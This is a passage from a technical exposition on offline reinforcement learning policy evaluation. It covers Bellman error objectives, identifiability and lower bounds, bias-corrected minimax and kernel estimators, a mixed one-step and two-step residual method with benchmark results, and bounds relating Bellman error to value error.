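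The data determine this objective's value and its minimisers, even when F is not linear, but it is not the Bellman error of the underlying process. The errors of −½ at A₁ and +½ at A₂ cancel before squaring, so the objective can be zero while the value error is 1/8. The objective is never larger than the MSBE, and Patterson and colleagues note that its solution may differ from the MSBE's.

In these examples the identifiable Bellman error equals the PBE, because F contains every function of the features. In general the two differ, as in the deterministic two-state process where F contains the functions (w, 2w). The features there are 1 and 2, so h can take a separate value in each state, and the identifiable Bellman error is the full MSBE. At γ = 0.9 its minimiser is still w = 0.294, while LSTD returns −5. Restricting h therefore removes the ambiguity about hidden states but does not settle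 which of the two objectives to use.

Searching over every function of the features is infeasible, so in practice h comes from a smaller class. If that class, G, is convex, this gives the generalised PBE described earlier.

### When the log records the full state

The identifiable Bellman error equals the MSBE if the features identify the state or if h can use the complete record. Sutton and Barto's objection then does not apply, and they acknowledge that an analyst who observed the state sequence could estimate these quantities. However, they call non-learnability probably the strongest reason not to pursue the MSBE and conclude that it is limited to settings with a model. That conclusion is too broad for offline work, where the analyst often derives the features from a richer log and can still use that log to fit h.

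The same objection applies if the log omits something that matters. Two patients may have identical charts but differ in an unrecorded symptom that affects how they respond to treatment. We can't detect this from the data, because a process that splits one recorded state into several hidden states is consistent with any log of single transitions.

Even when the log records everything, the distribution of the data may determine the MSBE while a realistic sample gives almost no information about it. Suppose that A in the two-branch process has a million numbered versions, all visible to the analyst, and that each episode starts in one of them at random. In the random variant, a new coin toss at every visit to a numbered state decides whether the next state is B or C. In the fixed variant, one coin toss for each numbered state, made before logging began, decides its next state permanently. Every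 function in F assigns the same value to all the numbered states. The function (½, 1, 0) has an MSBE of 0 in the random variant and about 1/8 in the fixed one.

An analyst can tell the two variants apart only if a number repeats in the logs. In 100 episodes, the chance of any repeat is about half a percent. In 10,000 episodes there are about 50 repeated pairs, which are enough to tell the variants apart because both visits always lead to the same place in the fixed variant. The number of episodes needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. If a continuous reading replaces the number, no repeats occur, and the analyst has to assume that nearby readings lead to similar outcomes.

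### Realizability and coverage are not enough

The fixed variant violates realizability because its numbered states have true values near 1 or 0, which F can't represent. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that assuming Q^π ∈ F does not solve the problem, even with good coverage.

"Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation" (Foster et al., 2021) proves a lower bound under concentrability, a stronger condition than coverage of the target policy. Concentrability requires μ to cover, with density ratio at most C, the state-action pairs that any policy visits at any time step. The paper constructs a family of processes with up to S states, two actions and C = 16, and a class F of two functions that contains the Q-function of every policy. Any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) transitions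 fails to find a good policy in at least one of these processes. The same bound applies to estimating the value of a fixed policy. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no guarantee under these conditions can depend only on C, γ and the size of F.

The construction has two groups of processes, in which only the choice in the start state matters. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random state from a hidden subset of many intermediate states. The paper calls the states in this subset planted. Planted states lead to X or Y, and unplanted states lead to Z or Y. X, Y and Z repeat forever, with reward 1 in X and 0 in Y. The reward in Z makes planted and unplanted states equally valuable.

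| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Overall frequency of X, Y and Z as next states | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of every intermediate state, at γ = 0.9 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

Half of the transitions in the log start in intermediate states, planted or not. The log contains no transitions that start in Z, so the analyst never sees the reward there. This is consistent with concentrability because no policy can reach Z from the start state.

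F contains f₁ and f₂, the true functions for groups 1 and 2. At γ = 0.9, if the log comes from group 1, the wrong function f₂ has a Bellman error of +2.25 at planted states, −2.25 at unplanted ones and zero at every other logged pair. These errors cancel because half of the intermediate states are planted. In group 2, f₁ has an error of −2.25 at the planted quarter and +0.75 at the rest, and these also cancel. The PBE is therefore zero for both functions in both groups. The expected squared TD error is about 4.2 for f₁ and 10.1 for f₂ in both groups, so with enough data, minimising it selects f₁ even when the log comes from group 2. Only the MSBE distinguishes the right function from the wrong one, and estimating it requires knowing which states are planted.

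Any state that follows action 2 in the log must be planted, but this helps only if the same state also starts another transition in the log. With a million intermediate states and 1,000 transitions, the expected number of such matches is about 0.03.

Foster and colleagues call this phenomenon over-coverage, because the log includes states that no policy can reach. If the log contained only reachable intermediate states, the analyst could immediately identify the group from the frequency of X. Covering more states makes this problem harder because the analyst can't tell which ones are relevant.

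Several stronger assumptions avoid the lower bound:

- With deterministic dynamics, minimising the empirical MSBE works under realizability and concentrability.
- An algorithm by Xie and Jiang needs only realizability if every possible next state is well covered, including those that no policy reaches from the start. Here Z violates that condition.
- Bellman completeness is sufficient, but here it would require a class with exponentially many functions, because applying T to the wrong function gives a result that depends on which states are planted.
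- A class containing the true density ratio also helps, as in the result by van der Laan and Kallus. In this construction the ratio is zero at unplanted states, so without prior knowledge that class would need a function for every possible subset.

### Whether full trajectories help

A log of complete trajectories would make the problem in this construction easy to solve, because every episode that begins with action 2 passes through a planted state and ends in X or Y. Foster and colleagues also proved a bound for logs that mix the distributions of real policies, but it too applies to separate transitions. They left the trajectory case open.

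In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) proved that the number of trajectories needed for policy evaluation can grow exponentially with the horizon H, even if F contains Q^π, a single behaviour policy generates the log and C grows only as H³. To prevent trajectories from revealing too much, they repeat each time step many times. During the repeats, one action replaces the current state with a fresh draw from the log's distribution, so by the end the state usually carries no information about earlier steps.

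They also showed that the target policy's coverage in a process with merged states determines how much data an analyst needs in the worst case. If every function in F gives two states the same values, and each state appears at most once in the data, the analyst can do no better than to treat them as one state. Merging states this way produces a new process whose transition probabilities are averages weighted by the log. The target policy's coverage can be far worse in this process than in the original.

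In their example, two of the three states at each step are merged. The target policy leaves the merged group within two steps from either state, but the log mostly contains the state from which that policy stays in the group for one more step. In the merged process, the target policy therefore stays in the group for much longer, while the fraction of logged data in the group at least halves at each step. With H = 20, their bounds give the target policy at least a 2.7% chance of being in the group at the last step of the merged process, compared with less than one in a million for the log.

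This lower bound assumes only that F contains the Q-function of the target policy. Trajectories do help if every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features. In that case, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* shows that a sample size of order C³H⁷d³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is enough to find a policy within ε of the best one. This is polynomial in the horizon and doesn't depend on the number of states. Foster and colleagues' first construction also satisfies the linear assumption, with d = 2, so for that class of problems, whether the task is feasible can depend on whether the log keeps its transitions in sequence.

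## Estimators that correct the bias

A variance term biases the empirical MSBE, so an analyst who can estimate that variance can subtract it. If the log has two independent next states for every state-action pair, the subtraction works for any function class. If it has only one, the analyst has to estimate the variance by fitting a second function to the targets, and the class this function is chosen from determines which objective the method minimises.

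### Two next states for every pair

Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the TD errors of f on two independent next states, s'₁ and s'₂, that follow the same pair. As Baird's remedy implies, the average of δ₁δ₂ over the log is an unbiased estimate of the MSBE. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, write the correction as an explicit subtraction:

δ₁² − ½γ²(f(s'₁,π) − f(s'₂,π))².

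Half the squared difference between two independent draws has a mean equal to their variance, so the second term removes the noise, assuming rewards are deterministic. The two forms agree when averaged over the order of the two next states, because δ₁δ₂ = ½(δ₁² + δ₂²) − ½(δ₁ − δ₂)².

Duan and colleagues study the optimal policy's Q-function in processes that last H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, but the algebra is the same for a fixed target policy. They prove that the function f̂ that minimises this estimate over F satisfies, with probability at least 1 − p,

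MSBE(f̂) ≤ min over f in F of MSBE(f) + cH²√(log(1/p)/n) + a complexity term,

where c is a constant. The complexity term uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the best function in a class can match random signs on n data points. For d linear features of bounded size it is at most H√(2d/n) at each step. The theorem doesn't assume realizability, completeness or coverage, so F can be badly wrong and f̂ will still have nearly the smallest MSBE in F. That is also the limit of the result. In the shared-state process, where the MSBE has its minimum at (½, ¾, ¼), f̂ converges to those values.

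Collecting such data takes a simulator, or a system that can return to its previous state. Duan and colleagues show that no algorithm has a comparable guarantee with only one next state per pair. For every number of states S and sample size n, they construct a process with a single action and a class of two functions for which the expected excess MSBE is at least a constant times min(1, √S/n). With a trillion states, √S is a million, and a log starts to contain repeated pairs at roughly that many transitions.

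### Subtracting the noise with a second regression

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos proposed in 2008 to estimate the noise by regression. Recall that L(g;f) is the mean squared error of g as a predictor of the targets r + γf(s',π). With f fixed, this is an ordinary regression loss, and it splits in the usual way:

L(g;f) = ‖g − Tf‖²_μ + E_μ[Var(r + γf(s',π) | s,a)].

The variance depends on f but is the same for every g, including g = f. Subtracting one loss from the other therefore cancels it:

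L(f;f) − L(g;f) = ‖f − Tf‖²_μ − ‖g − Tf‖²_μ.

The right side is largest when g is as close as possible to Tf. The analyst chooses an auxiliary class G and computes the corrected estimate

max over g in G of [L(f;f) − L(g;f)],

with averages over the log in place of expectations, and then picks the f in F for which it is smallest. If G contains Tf, the corrected estimate converges to the MSBE.

In the two-branch example, let G contain every function of A, B and C. The best g is then Tf, and L(Tf;f) is the noise term.

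| Candidate (A, B, C) | L(f;f) | Smallest L(g;f) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, 1, 0), the truth | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| (½, ¾, ¼) | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |

The corrected estimates equal the MSBEs, and the true values now have the lowest score. On the log of ten episodes with six visits to B, the corrected estimate is zero at LSTD's answer, (0.6, 1, 0). At the true values it is 0.125 − 0.12 = 0.005, which is above zero because of the six-to-four split.

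Many analyses set G equal to F, which turns the requirement that G contain Tf for every f in F into Bellman completeness. Duan and colleagues prefer a separate helper class, which is less demanding because G must contain Tf for every f in F but need not contain Tg for its own members g. Jiang and Xie describe a way to build both classes from a list of candidate models of the environment. F contains each model's Q-function, and G contains the result of applying each model's Bellman operator to each function in F. With M models, G has at most M² functions. The guarantees depend on the logarithm of G's size, which is at most 2 log M.

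### How the auxiliary class sets the objective

Now suppose that G is a linear class that contains f but not Tf. The member of G closest to Tf is ΠTf, where Π projects onto G, so the corrected estimate converges to

‖f − Tf‖²_μ − ‖ΠTf − Tf‖²_μ.

Since f and ΠTf both belong to G, the Pythagorean identity for linear classes applies, and this expression equals

‖f − ΠTf‖²_μ.

If G = F, this is the projected Bellman error. A method meant to estimate the MSBE then estimates the PBE instead, because g can remove the noise only by regression, which also removes the part of Tf that G can't express.

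The same algebra holds for sample averages over a finite log. When F and G are the same linear class and the sample version of the matrix A is invertible, the corrected estimate reaches its minimum of zero exactly at the LSTD solution. If G does not contain f, the Pythagorean step fails and the estimate can be negative. For example, at f = Q^π it equals minus the squared distance from Q^π to G.

As a linear G grows beyond F, ‖f − ΠTf‖² can only increase, and it reaches the MSBE when G contains Tf. The analyst can also admit the extra functions gradually by subtracting a penalty κ‖g − Π_F g‖² inside the maximum, where Π_F projects onto F. For f in F, the objective then works out to

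PBE(f) + t‖Tf − Π_F Tf‖²_μ, with t = 1/(1 + κ).

The objective is the PBE at t = 0 and the MSBE at t = 1. The table below shows its minimiser for two deterministic processes from earlier, the two-state process (γ = 0.9, rewards 0 and 1) and the shared-state process.

| t | Two-state process: w (most accurate: 5.8) | Shared-state process: value of B (true: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (PBE) | −5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −1.28 | 0.95 |
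| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| 1 (MSBE) | 0.29 | 0.75 |

Raising t improves the answer in one process and worsens it in the other, so the best G depends on the environment. In the two-state process, no value of t brings the answer near 5.8.

### Testing the TD error against another function

Write h = f − g. For every single transition,

(f − r − γf(s',π))² − (g − r − γf(s',π))² = 2hδ_f − h².

The corrected estimate is therefore the maximum over h of the average of 2hδ_f − h², the dual form that Patterson, White and White used to define the identifiable Bellman error. Jiang and Xie trace its use for the Bellman error to Dai and colleagues, who derived it through convex duality. The two versions need similar assumptions, because requiring G to contain Tf amounts to requiring the class of test functions h to contain f − Tf.

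The best h is again the Bellman error, and any other h gives a value that is too low by the squared μ-weighted distance between h and the Bellman error.

If h ranges over a linear class H, the best h is the projection of f − Tf onto H, and the maximum is ‖Π_H(f − Tf)‖²_μ, the generalised PBE. Patterson and colleagues recover the older objectives from it by changing H. It is the ordinary PBE if F is linear and H = F, and the MSBE if H is the class of all functions. If H is the span of a network's gradients at its current weights, it is the nonlinear PBE of Maei and colleagues.

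Convexity of H alone does not make the maximum equal the squared length of the projection, although Patterson and colleagues state that it does. Suppose the Bellman error is 3 at every pair and H contains the constants between −1 and 1. The projection and the maximizing h are both 1, so the squared length of the projection is 1, while the maximum is 2·1·3 − 1² = 5 and the MSBE is 9. The equality holds if H also contains every positive multiple of its members, as a linear class does. A network with bounded outputs or a limit on the size of its weights can violate this condition.

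### Kernels and chosen test functions

The term −h² keeps h from growing without limit, and other limits on h lead to other losses. Feng, Li and Liu (2019) take h from the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a space of functions built from a similarity measure K between state-action pairs. The largest average of hδ over this ball has a closed form, and its square is

E[δ_f(x) K(x, x̃) δ_f(x̃)],

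where x and x̃ stand for the pairs in two independent transitions. The two next states are independent, so the product of the TD errors averages to the product of the Bellman errors at x and x̃. The second sample that Baird needed now comes from a different transition, and the analyst estimates the loss by averaging over pairs of distinct transitions in the log.

The kernel K determines which pairs of transitions count toward the loss. If K is 1 for identical state-action pairs and 0 otherwise, only repeated visits contribute, and the loss is a reweighted version of the MSBE. If K is 1 everywhere, the loss is the square of the average Bellman error, so positive and negative errors cancel across all state-action pairs. With K(x, x̃) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x̃) and a linear F, the loss is the squared length of Aθ − b, which is the PBE without the matrix C⁻¹ and is zero at the same weights as LSTD. A narrower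 kernel reduces cancellation but leaves fewer pairs of transitions in the average, so the estimate is noisier. Patterson and colleagues point out that pairing transitions does not solve the problem of hidden states, which leave the MSBE undetermined whatever estimator is used.

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, drop the squared term and minimise the largest absolute average of wδ over a class W of weight functions. The intended w is the ratio of the target policy's visits to the log's visits, because the average Bellman error under that ratio determines the error in the estimated return. Since the average is linear in w, testing against a few functions also tests against any combination of them whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most 1. If f is a table and W contains an indicator function for each state-action pair, the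 loss is zero only when f is the value function of the process whose transition frequencies match the log.

A related approach keeps every candidate that passes a set of tests. Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, retain all f in F for which

|average of hδ_f| ≤ √(ρ/n) · √(average of h² + λ)

for every test function h in H. Here λ is a small constant and ρ grows with the logarithms of the sizes of F and H. The smallest and largest returns that the surviving candidates predict form a confidence interval. The division by the size of h connects this test to the dual form. Maximising 2hδ − h² over all multiples of one function h gives (average of hδ)² divided by the average of h². With λ = 0, then, the surviving candidates are those whose dual estimate is at most ρ/n.

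Zanette and Wainwright consider several test classes. If H contains all differences between members of F, the tests reduce to LSTD's equations when F is linear and extend LSTD to nonlinear classes. If H contains the Bellman error of every f in F, each candidate that passes the tests has a root mean squared Bellman error of order √(ρ/n). H can also include the density ratio. A union of these classes has the best of their guarantees, but each added function raises ρ, which loosens every test.

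The interval is valid only if some candidate in F passes all the tests in expectation and also predicts the right return from the start. In the two-state process with unlimited data, the test function (1, 2) leaves only w = −5, so the interval has zero width and is wrong. Adding the test function (2, −1), which requires w = 0.56, leaves no candidates, which shows that F is misspecified.

### The guarantee under completeness

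The corrected estimator has a finite-sample guarantee if F is finite, G = F, and F is Bellman complete and contains Q^π. Let V_max = R_max/(1−γ) be the largest possible return, let values in F lie between 0 and V_max, and let p be the allowed probability of failure (papers usually write δ, which here denotes the TD error). Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the minimiser f̂ satisfies

MSBE(f̂) ≤ constant · ε, with ε = V_max² log(|F|/p)/n.

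Jiang and Xie present the proof as a chain of inequalities that compares f̂ with Q^π.

- **The score of f̂ can't be much lower than its MSBE.** By completeness, Tf̂ is in G, so the corrected estimate at f̂ is at least L(f̂;f̂) − L(Tf̂;f̂) on the log. For any f, one transition contributes (f − Tf)(f + Tf − 2Y) to this difference, where Y is the target. The mean is MSBE(f). The second factor is at most 2V_max in size, so the variance is at most 4V_max² · MSBE(f). Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the deviation of an average from its mean using the variance, then gives a deviation of order √(ε·MSBE(f)) + ε for all f in F at once. The corrected estimate at f̂ is therefore at least ½MSBE(f̂) minus a multiple of ε.
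- **The score of Q^π is close to zero.** Its Bellman error is zero, so its score can be positive only if some g fits the noise in the log better than Q^π does. On average g does worse by ‖g − Q^π‖²_μ, and the variance is again proportional to this amount. The same inequality limits the gain from fitting noise to a multiple of ε.
- **The minimiser scores no higher than Q^π.** This holds because Q^π is in F. Combining the three statements bounds ½MSBE(f̂) by a multiple of ε.

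The MSBE falls as 1/n instead of the slower 1/√n because the variance shrinks along with the Bellman error. The proof doesn't use coverage, so the bound controls the Bellman error only under the distribution of the logged data. Conclusions about the value error need a separate argument.

The constants can be large. Xie and Jiang give them explicitly for the optimal policy's Q-function, following Chen and Jiang. With a million functions in each class, V_max = 100 and p = 0.05, the bound on the MSBE doesn't fall to 1 until there are about 36 million transitions. Such worst-case constants usually overstate how much data a method needs, but the factor V_max² is still a concern because it is 10,000 when γ = 0.99 and the largest reward is 1.

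### When the auxiliary class is too small or too large

If G misses Tf for some f, the corrected estimate is too low for that f by ‖ΠTf − Tf‖²_μ, or by the equivalent distance when G is not linear. With unlimited data, this gives

MSBE(f̂) ≤ min over F of MSBE(f) + the largest squared distance from any Tf to G.

Duan and colleagues prove a version of the bound that includes sampling error. The squared-distance term can make up almost all of the bound. In the two-state process with F = G and w restricted to between −5 and 5, the smallest MSBE is 0.47 and the largest squared distance is 10, so the bound is 10.47 before sampling error. The method returns w = −5, which has an MSBE of 10.

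If G is too large, g starts to fit the noise in the log. If every state-action pair occurs once and G can give each pair its own value, g matches every target exactly, L(g;f) is zero on the log, and the corrected estimate is the empirical MSBE with its full bias. In the version of the two-branch process with a million numbered start states, a g that depends on the number again gives (½, ¾, ¼) when no number repeats, while a g that depends only on the letter gives the right values.

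Between these extremes, the bias grows with the size of G. If G is linear with d features and contains f, and the noise has the same variance σ² at every pair, fitting g to the log adds σ²d/n to the corrected estimate on average. With the variance of 2,450 from the earlier example, 100 features and 10,000 transitions, this bias is 24.5, about as much as a Bellman error of 5 at every pair would add. It differs between candidates because σ² depends on f.

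The logarithm in the guarantee measures the same difficulty. In the construction of Foster and colleagues, G would need a function for each possible set of planted states. If there are a million intermediate states and half are planted, the logarithm of the number of such sets is about 690,000. The guarantee then requires a number of transitions proportional to the number of states, a requirement that function approximation was supposed to avoid.

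### The cost of the minimax problem

For linear classes the inner maximum has a closed form and the whole problem reduces to solving a linear system. Zanette and Wainwright's intervals take somewhat more computation in the linear case. Computing them involves using the d eigenvectors of the feature covariance matrix as test functions and solving a quadratic programme with two constraints for each.

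With neural networks, the analyst has to train f and h together, because each change to f changes the Bellman error that h is supposed to fit. The usual approach alternates gradient steps that raise the average of 2hδ_f − h² in h and lower it in f. For fixed h, the gradient with respect to the parameters of f is

2h · (∇f(s,a) − γ∇f(s',π)),

so h takes the place of the second TD error in Baird's method. If h is linear, these are GTD2's updates up to the choice of step sizes. In general, though, the objective is neither convex in the weights of f nor concave in the weights of h, and alternating steps can cycle or stall. Jiang and Xie consider it unclear whether the problem is tractable for networks. Patterson and colleagues instead used updates with gradient corrections, in the style of TDC, and report that their algorithm was more stable across runs and less sensitive to its settings on four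 control tasks.

FQE avoids the minimax problem by solving one regression at a time. If it converges to some f, that f is the best fit in F to its own targets. L(f;f) then equals the minimum of L(g;f) over g in F, so the corrected estimate with G = F is zero, its smallest possible value.

Before it converges, FQE may not control the Bellman error at all. Xie and Jiang illustrate this with a process in which state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 repeats forever, and every reward is zero. The log contains only transitions out of state 1. Each round of FQE sets the value of state 1 to γ times the previous value of state 2, but the regression does not constrain the new value of state 2. If that value changes from round to round, the Bellman error at state 1 can be of any size, even though all the data comes from that state. The minimax method always returns values with f(1) = γf(2), so the Bellman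 error at state 1 is zero. The value of state 2 remains arbitrary, since no estimator can recover it from this log.

### Mixing one-step and two-step errors

The estimators so far differ in how they test the Bellman error. A recent method also changes the error itself. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, fit a state-value function V to a weighted average of two errors,

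(1 − α)(TV − V) + α(T²V − V), with α between 0 and 1.

T²V looks two steps ahead, adding two rewards before it uses V. The mixed operator (1 − α)T + αT² has the same fixed point as T and multiplies the largest gap between two functions by at most

(1 − α)γ + αγ².

At γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.9 for α = 0, 0.855 for α = ½ and 0.81 for α = 1. The worst-case ratio of value error to mixed error falls from 10 to 6.9 to 5.3.

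This improvement is partly an effect of the units. The two-step error is the one-step error plus γ times its average at the next state, so with γ = 0.9 a one-step error of 1 everywhere becomes a two-step error of 1.9. The bound on the value error is 10 in both cases. Any real gain has to come from how a restricted class fits the different targets, and that can make the estimate better or worse. In the two-state process, with (1, 2) as the only test function, the solution is −5 at α = 0, about −26 at α = ½ and 34 at α = 1, while the most accurate w is 5.8.

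The two-step error also needs the product of two importance ratios, because the logged actions at both steps come from the behaviour policy. Its estimate is unbiased but noisier, so α sets the balance between bias and variance.

The method also introduces new test functions. Each is a linear combination of the current features and predictions of the features of the next two states. Neural networks trained on a separate part of the log make these predictions. The maximum over test functions has a closed form, and the resulting objective resembles the kernel loss with a kernel learned from the transitions. The predictions describe the behaviour policy's future states, which may differ from the target policy's.

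Biswas and colleagues tested the method with γ = 0.9 in two simulated environments and on four robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, repeating each experiment 100 times. In one simulated environment, the learner received only a noisy five-dimensional view of an eight-dimensional state. The table gives the mean squared value error on a fixed set of test states. The kernel baseline builds on Feng, Li and Liu's loss.

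| Environment | FQE | Kernel baseline | Mixed method, α = 0 | Mixed method, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, fully observed | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Simulated, partly observed | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Opening a door | 0.695 | 1.221 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.089 | 2.629 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Pressing a button | 0.011 | 0.139 | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |
| Opening a tap | 1.957 | 8.177 | 0.144 | 0.119 |

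The method beat FQE everywhere except in the simple, fully observed simulation, where its error was about eight times larger. Nearly all of its advantage was present at α = 0, which involves no mixing. On the door task, raising α from 0 to 1 lowered the squared bias from 0.046 to 0.038 and raised the variance from 0.038 to 0.046. The total error was lowest at α = ½, but only by about 2%, well within the standard error. The largest gain from mixing was 17%, on the tap task.

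Biswas and colleagues also compared their estimates of the policy's average value with those from three methods that estimate density ratios. Their estimates had the lowest mean squared error in five of the six environments, and the exception was again the fully observed simulation. They chose the best α in the table using the true values, so it is a diagnostic. They also tried selection rules that use only logged data, but these did not reliably find the best α.

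## What a small Bellman error says about value error

The estimators in the previous section are all meant to recover a candidate's Bellman error from noisy transitions. Even if one did so exactly, the candidate's distance from Q^π would still depend on where the errors occur and whether they have the same sign.

### The value error as a sum of Bellman errors

Write Δ = f − Q^π for the value error and ε = f − Tf for the Bellman error. Since Q^π = TQ^π, applying T to f = Q^π + Δ gives Tf = Q^π + γE[Δ(s',π)]. Subtracting this from f leaves

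ε(s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γE[Δ(s',π)].

The Bellman error is thus the value error at one pair minus the discounted value error one step later. Moving the last term to the other side gives Δ(s,a) = ε(s,a) + γE[Δ(s',π)], which is a Bellman equation with ε in place of the reward. The value error is therefore the discounted total of the Bellman errors along the target policy's path:

Δ(s,a) = E[ε(s₀,a₀) + γε(s₁,a₁) + γ²ε(s₂,a₂) + …] = E[ε]/(1−γ).

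The last average runs over the target policy's future visits from (s,a), with weight (1−γ)γᵗ on step t. Averaging over starting states as well gives the error in the policy's expected return. If J is the true expected return and J_f the estimate from f, then

J_f − J = E_{d^π}[ε]/(1−γ).

Jiang and Xie call this result Bellman error telescoping. When we add up the discounted Bellman errors along a trajectory, every value of f after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels.

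In the two-state process at γ = 0.9, the most accurate function in the class, w = 5.8, and LSTD's solution, w = −5, have similar MSBEs of 10.8 and 10, but their mean squared value errors are 6.4 and 298. The identity explains the difference. State 2 repeats forever, so a Bellman error there counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times in the value error of state 2 and 9 times in that of state 1. A Bellman error in state 1 counts only once, because the process never returns there. The MSBE gives the two states equal weight because both appear equally often in the log. LSTD's Bellman errors are 4 in state 1 and −2 in state 2, so its value errors are 4 − 18 = −14 in state 1 and −20 in state 2. With w = 5.8, the Bellman errors are −4.64 and 0.16, so the value errors are −3.2 and 1.6.

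### From the Bellman error to a guarantee

If the Bellman error is at most m in absolute value at every state-action pair, the identity bounds the value error at every pair:

max |Δ| ≤ m/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99, the value error is at most 100 times the largest Bellman error. This bound makes no assumption about the function class or the policy, but it needs the largest error over all state-action pairs, whereas fitting controls only an average under μ. In a log that visits a million pairs equally often, the MSBE can be 0.0001 even when the Bellman error at one pair is 10. If the target policy stays at that pair, the value error there is 1,000. Lee and Yang bound the largest error for the optimal Q-function by summing the squared Bellman errors over all pairs instead of averaging them, which is practical only when the analyst can enumerate the pairs.

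Coverage gives a bound that uses the average. The argument has four lines:

|J_f − J| = |E_{d^π}[ε]|/(1−γ)

≤ E_{d^π}[|ε|]/(1−γ)

≤ √(E_{d^π}[ε²])/(1−γ)

≤ √C · √(E_μ[ε²])/(1−γ).

The equality is the telescoping identity, which holds for any f and any log. Taking absolute values ignores any cancellation between positive and negative errors along the policy's path. Replacing the average size by the root mean square is exact when all errors have the same size and very loose when a few pairs account for most of the error. Only the last line needs coverage. It changes the weighting from the target policy's visits to the logged data, using d^π/μ ≤ C to bound E_{d^π}[ε²] by C times the MSBE.

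Realizability and completeness are needed at an earlier stage, to make the MSBE of the fitted function small. Combining the guarantee for the corrected estimator with the coverage bound gives, up to a constant,

|J_f − J| ≤ V_max/(1−γ) · √(C log(|F|/p)/n).

This guarantee requires a lot of data when the horizon is long. Suppose γ = 0.99, C = 2 and rewards are at most 1, so that returns are at most 100. To guarantee an error of at most 1 in the return, the MSBE must be below 0.00005. With a million functions in F and p = 0.05, that takes about 3.4 billion transitions, before multiplying by the constant. Both figures are for the worst case.

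The constant C is often larger than necessary. E_{d^π}[ε] equals the average of (d^π/μ)·ε under μ, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mean square of the ratio under μ can replace its maximum. Suppose one pair appears once in 10,000 logged steps and once in 100 steps under the target policy, and the two distributions are proportional elsewhere. Then C is 100, but the mean square is about 2.

These bounds concern the average return. Jiang and Xie require more coverage for f to be accurate at individual pairs. For the mean squared value error under a distribution ν to be small, the log must cover the pairs that the target policy would visit after starting from ν. If ν = μ, the log must cover the pairs that the policy would visit after starting from any logged pair, including pairs it would never reach from an ordinary starting state.

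*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* uses this stronger condition to correct an existing predictor with a small sample from the target policy. The method groups states by a learned model of the predictor's errors and adds one correction per group. The model can learn from complete returns, which measure the value error directly, or from one-step TD errors, which measure the Bellman error. One-step data is easier to collect, but two states with the same Bellman error can have different value errors because different states follow them. The paper's bound for one-step training therefore has a term that remains even when the error model is perfect.

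### When only the average feature matters

Linear features can make coverage much easier to satisfy. If F is linear and Bellman complete, then f and Tf are both linear in φ, so the Bellman error is too: ε = φᵀu for some vector u. Let φ̄ be the average feature vector under d^π, and let Σ = E_μ[φφᵀ], the matrix called C in the formula for the PBE. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(E_{d^π}[ε])² = (φ̄ᵀu)² ≤ (φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄) · (uᵀΣu).

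The last factor is the MSBE, so the less demanding coverage measure introduced earlier, φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄, replaces the density ratio C. The log only has to contain enough variation in the direction φ̄.

For example, suppose there is one feature, the log contains pairs where it is 1 or −1, and the target policy visits pairs where it is 10 and pairs where it is −10 equally often. The density ratio is infinite, but the feature averages zero under the target policy, so the Bellman errors 10u and −10u cancel and the estimated return is exactly right for any u. The root-mean-square step in the general argument would give a factor of 100 here. Jiang and Xie note that this step can be "surprisingly loose". The cancellation helps only with the average return, and the values at individual pairs can still be wrong.

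The argument requires completeness, which the class (10θ, 9θ) in the one-state process lacks. The Bellman error for this class is θ − 1 at "left" and 0 at "right". Unless θ = 1, this error is not a multiple of the feature (10, 9), so the first step of the argument fails. This is why a good value of the measure did not help when the log contained only "right".

### Equal value errors, very different Bellman errors

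Even with perfect coverage, the bound allows the Bellman error and the value error to differ widely. Fujimoto and colleagues compare two candidates that are both wrong by exactly 1 at every pair. One adds 1 to every true value, so its Bellman error is 1 − γ everywhere, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The other adds +1 or −1 at random, independently at each pair. If each pair has a single successor, the error at a pair and the discounted error at its successor partly cancel half the time, leaving an absolute Bellman error of 0.01, and add the other half, giving 1.99. The average absolute Bellman error is 1, and the MSBE is nearly 20,000 times that of the constant offset.

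The MSBE ranks these two candidates in the wrong order for estimating the average return. The constant offset makes the estimated return wrong by 1, whereas random errors largely average out over many starting states. The order can also be wrong for the value error at each pair. Adding 100 to every value gives a Bellman error of 1, while random errors of ±2 give an average absolute Bellman error of 2, so the candidate with the smaller Bellman error has 50 times the value error at every pair. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that both gaps can be arbitrarily large.

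The possible range follows from ε(s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γE[Δ(s',π)]. The Bellman error can't exceed 1 + γ times the largest value error, so

max |ε|/(1+γ) ≤ max |Δ| ≤ max |ε|/(1−γ).

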